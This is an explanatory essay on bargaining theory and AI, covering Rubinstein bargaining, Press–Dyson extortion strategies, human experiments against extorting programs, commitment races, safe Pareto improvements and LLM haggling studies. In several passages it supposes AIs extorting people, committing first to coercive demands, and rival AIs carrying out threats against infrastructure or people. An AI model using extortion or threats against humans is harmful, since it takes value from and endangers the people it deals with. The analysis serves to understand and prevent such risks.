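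These alternatives depend on what other people and AIs can do together. In another of Talamàs's examples, a chef can make 100 with a maître d', or 80 with an ordinary manager. Chefs and maîtres d' split their 100 evenly, so a manager must offer a chef 50 and keeps the other 30. If chefs and maîtres d' could make 110 together, chefs would expect 55 and managers would keep only 25. People who work with AIs could lose out in the same way if the AIs became better at working with each other.

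### The cost of being in a hurry

Nash's theory leaves out how the two sides reach a deal. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models them as taking turns making offers until one side accepts. Both sides lose from delay, so each accepts an offer at least as good as waiting for its own turn.

Suppose the AI makes the first offer and has a discount factor of 0.99, while the human's is 0.90. Let x be the AI's share when it makes the offer, and y its share when the human does. The human must offer the AI 99 per cent of what it could get by waiting, so y = 0.99x. The AI must offer the human 90 per cent of what the human could get by waiting, so 1 − x = 0.9(1 − y). Solving the two equations gives

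x = (1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.92.

The AI takes about 92 per cent, and the human accepts at once. Going first matters very little here, since the AI would still get 91 per cent if the human made the first offer. Patience matters far more. If the human's discount factor were also 0.99, the AI would get only slightly more than half.

The AI keeps this advantage even if talks speed up. As the time between offers shrinks to zero, the AI's share approaches the human's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the human discounts the future ten times as fast as the AI, the AI gets 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A person who needs next month's rent would be no more patient if an AI representative attended every round for them.

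Rubinstein also considers bargainers who pay a fixed cost for each round instead of discounting the future. If the side that makes the first offer has the lower cost, it takes everything. A person whose time is worth $20 a round would be in a very weak position against an AI that spends one cent. In this case a representative would help, because it could bargain almost as cheaply as the AI.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the outcome of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree shrinks toward zero, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that talks will break down.

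### What intelligence could change

Neither formula contains a term for intelligence. If the disagreement points in the first example stayed the same, a superintelligence would still get 80. Both theories assume that each side knows the other's situation and reasons perfectly, so neither side can outwit the other.

Greater intelligence could still change the numbers in the formulas. An AI might find better alternatives to a deal, or ways to make the human's alternatives worse. It might also be more patient because it costs little to run and has no living expenses. People could change the numbers too, for example by keeping a second supplier or enough savings to wait.

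Private information gives a weaker bargainer some protection that the formulas leave out. Suppose an AI sells something that costs it 50. It thinks the buyer is equally likely to value it at 80 or 100, and it can make one final offer. It would earn 30 by charging 80, but only 25 on average by charging 100, because half the time the buyer would refuse. The AI therefore charges 80, and a buyer who values the product at 100 gains 20. If the AI can work out from the buyer's messages or past purchases that this buyer would pay 100, it charges 100 and the buyer gains nothing.

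### Extortion in a repeated game

A player can also take an unfair share by sticking to a fixed rule. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found rules that do this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in A and B's game (5, 3, 1 and 0). A player using these rules needs to remember only the previous round. Here is one.

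| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

It looks like an ordinary, slightly selfish form of tit for tat. But over many rounds, it forces the average payoffs to satisfy

extorter's payoff − 1 = 3 × (victim's payoff − 1),

whatever the victim does. The 1 is what each would get if both always defected, and the 3 is the extortion factor. The extorter gains three times as much as the victim from any cooperation between them.

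If the victim always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. The victim averages 7/11 × 3 = 1.91, and the extorter averages 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 3.73. Always cooperating is still the victim's best reply. The victim can lower the extorter's payoff only by lowering its own, and a victim that always defects averages 1.

The extorter cannot raise its demand without limit. With a factor of 10, a victim that always cooperates gets 1.31 and the extorter gets 4.13. As the factor grows, the victim's payoff falls towards 1, leaving it almost no reason to cooperate.

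Press and Dyson prove that a player with a longer memory has no advantage over one that remembers only the last round. The extorter's power comes from its commitment to the rule. According to Press and Dyson, it could leave its program running unattended, and even a far more intelligent opponent could not get a better deal from it.

If the extorter might still give way, the game resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. The victim might refuse for a while, even though this hurts both players, in the hope of a better offer.

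### People who refuse to give in

People often do refuse extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 German biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know what kind of opponent they faced. Half played against extorters and half against generous programs, which also rewarded cooperation but never earned more than their partner in the long run.

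| | Against extorters | Against generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which people cooperated | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Cooperation in the last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| People who never cooperated in the last ten rounds | a third | 1 in 30 |

The extorting programs earned more than the people they played against, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs (€0.19 to €0.21 a round, compared with about €0.24). When people cooperated 10 per cent less with the harsher extorting program, they lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program about 2.9 cents.

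Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students just needed more time to learn that cooperating earned them more, because the generous programs were equally complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

A later experiment suggests that this resistance may be weaker against an AI. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about as much with extorters as with generous programs. More than half of the extorters averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. This may be because people see little point in punishing a machine that cannot feel ashamed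 or change its mind.

Extortion also works better when one side can replace the other. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 29 players could replace a partner during the game, and 13 of them behaved like extorters. The extorters earned an average of 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the rest, while their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. An AI that could choose among millions of workers would have the same kind of power over each of them.

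Competition can also make extortion worthwhile. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that people who behaved like extorters earned less from the game than generous players did. They earned more in total only because of a €10 bonus for beating their partner, and they did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted. A company that judged its AI by whether it beat the other side might encourage extortion in the same way, even if this reduced the company's earnings.

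In the experiment reported in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people's attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

### Races to commit first

A victim can also commit, by resolving never to accept an unfair share. If both sides commit, they may get nothing. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, and each can bind itself before the talks to accept no less than 80. If both do so, no division can meet both demands.

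| | B stays flexible | B commits to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A commits to 80** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

If B is flexible, A gains 30 by committing. If B has already committed and A knows it, A does best to accept 20. Each side therefore wants to commit first. This is a game of Chicken, in which a driver wins by being the first to visibly throw away the steering wheel.

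If neither side can see whether the other has committed, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 0.6. They then clash 36 per cent of the time, and each averages 32 instead of the 50 it would get if both stayed flexible.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that advanced AIs could get caught in such races. His argument concerns consequentialists, which he defines as agents that choose only by the consequences of their options, even if someone's past malice created those options. A consequentialist would accept 20 from a bully because 20 is better than nothing. This gives others a reason to bully it, and gives it a reason to commit first.

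Kokotajlo thinks agents that commit too early can cause disasters, and that building AIs that can modify themselves may create this danger. He described his claims as strong but "weakly held" when he wrote the post, though he later added that they had held up over time. The students who punished extorters were not consequentialists in his sense. Their anger cost them money, but an opponent who expected it would have had less reason to try extortion.

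An AI that can rewrite its own code could bind itself much faster than a parliament could pass a law, so it might often commit before humans do. Humans could prepare by committing early to refuse certain demands, much as some governments have a policy of not paying ransoms. Such a policy works only if the AI knows about it before making its own commitment and believes humans will follow it.

Openness can prevent dangerous commitments or encourage them. Clifton points out that a country that monitors a rival closely can discover a doomsday device before it is finished. But openness also makes threats more useful. In a game of chicken, a driver has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it. A compulsory delay before commitments take effect would give each side time to withdraw its own after seeing the other's, but the sides might then race to exploit the withdrawal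 rules.

### Making a clash less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The change is safe if this holds however the bargaining would otherwise have gone, so both sides can accept it without predicting who would have won.

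Suppose A and B are AI agents whose human principals tell them to make token commitments instead of real ones, but to bargain exactly as they would with real ones. An agent that commits alone still gets 80, but if both commit, the principals split the 100 evenly instead of losing it. With the probabilities in the example, each side's average rises from 32 to 50.

The agents must treat a clash of tokens as if it were a real disaster. Otherwise both would commit every time, since a clash would no longer harm them. A principal who had expected to get 80 under the old rules would then get only 50, and would refuse to change the rules.

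*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a way for programs that can read each other's code to avoid wasteful outcomes. The programs first compute what their usual strategies would produce. If the result is wasteful, they replace it with one that is better for both, a step called renegotiation.

A related idea, which Clifton calls surrogate goals, protects an agent from threats. A developer gives an AI an extra, unimportant goal, such as preventing the destruction of a worthless object, and makes the AI care about it as much as its principal cares about what really matters. Someone who wants to threaten the AI can then threaten the object instead, and nobody loses anything of value if they carry out the threat.

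Clifton also describes a way to settle a dispute over something the sides cannot divide. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100. The first would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. War is therefore worth 50 on average to the first and 10 to the second. If they instead let a simulator they both trust pick the winner with the same odds, the first gets 70 on average and the second gets 30. As in the bargaining model of war, both do better without fighting, but the loser must be willing to accept the result.

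None of these methods makes the division fairer. A human who would have given in to a demand for 80 still gets 20. Each side also needs a way to check that the other's agent will follow its new instructions.

When bargaining fails, people who are not part of it could suffer even more than the bargainers. Two AIs that carry out their threats might destroy power stations, computer networks or farmland that humans need. If one AI serves humans, its rival may threaten people directly because the first AI cares about them. Clifton expects the losses from failed bargaining to grow, perhaps enormously, as AIs become more capable.

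A safe Pareto improvement between the AIs would remove some of this danger, but it only has to be an improvement for the players, not for anyone else. If two AIs are fighting over land where people live, an agreement to divide the land peacefully may be better for both AIs but no better for the people.

### How AI models negotiate

Current AI models are far from the perfect bargainers in these theories. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the list price. The seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. They could exchange messages for up to 30 rounds.

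The table compares pairs of agents on the 39 negotiations that every pair completed. DeepSeek-R1 was the stronger model, and the change in price is relative to a negotiation between two copies of it. The Qwen models are made by Alibaba, and 7B and 14B are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
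| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

A weak model cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. In percentage terms, profit could fall even more than price. If a product costs the seller 80 and normally sells for 100, a price 14 per cent lower cuts the seller's profit from 20 to 6.

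Total profit depended on how many deals a model completed as well as the prices it got. OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices but completed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 balanced the two better and made about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. Larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and sellers.

Some agents made mistakes that no theory of rational bargaining would predict. Qwen 7B exceeded its budget in about 12 per cent of cases as a buyer and went below cost in about 8 per cent as a seller. Some buyers told the seller their budget, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary. Sellers then raised their offers towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the list price. Other buyers kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until they ran out of rounds.

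Agents with larger budgets also bargained less hard. Although instructed to get the lowest price possible, they got discounts up to 9 percentage points smaller than agents with small budgets did. A person might therefore save money by understating their budget to an agent.

These models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. The experiment also tested AI agents only against each other, and it relied on GPT-4o to estimate wholesale costs and to decide when the agents had reached a deal.

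Better rules can prevent some negotiations from failing. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compared free conversation with a procedure in which two agents took turns making formal offers. The procedure raised the share of talks that ended in agreement from about 97 to 100 per cent with one model, and from about 93 to 100 per cent with another.

They also tested an auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. One model bid exactly what the item was worth to it in all 30 trials. The other did so only once, though its bids were usually close. The right bidder still won every time, which shows that small errors in judgement need not change the outcome when the procedure is good. However, when three agents tried to divide goods, they succeeded in only 4.2 per cent of trials, so the results provide little evidence about bargaining among larger groups.

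### Skill, information or mistakes

The haggling experiment suggests that much of the stronger model's advantage came from its opponent's mistakes. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, it gave large discounts to almost any buyer, skilled or not, and replacing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, replacing the seller's model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 points.

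Information also affected prices, since buyers who revealed a large budget often paid more. But Zhu and colleagues did not separate the effect of information from that of bargaining skill. They could have done so by telling some sellers the buyer's budget and comparing strong and weak models that had the same information. Project Deal also found a price gap between stronger and weaker models but did not separate these causes either.

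Mistakes are the easiest of the three to prevent. A few lines of ordinary code could block any purchase above a person's budget, however persuasive the seller's agent was. Keeping information private is harder, because a capable AI might infer what a person would pay from how quickly they reply or what they have bought before. The extortion experiments are the main evidence here on how people respond to a hard bargainer, but none tested people against a capable AI. The extorters were either other people or fixed programs that couldn't talk or adapt to a particular person.

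Someone facing a much better negotiator might do best not to negotiate. A seller who names one price and refuses to discuss it, as most shops already do, gives an AI buyer no chance to use its skill. The seller still needs to choose a sensible price, and the AI must want the product enough not to go elsewhere.
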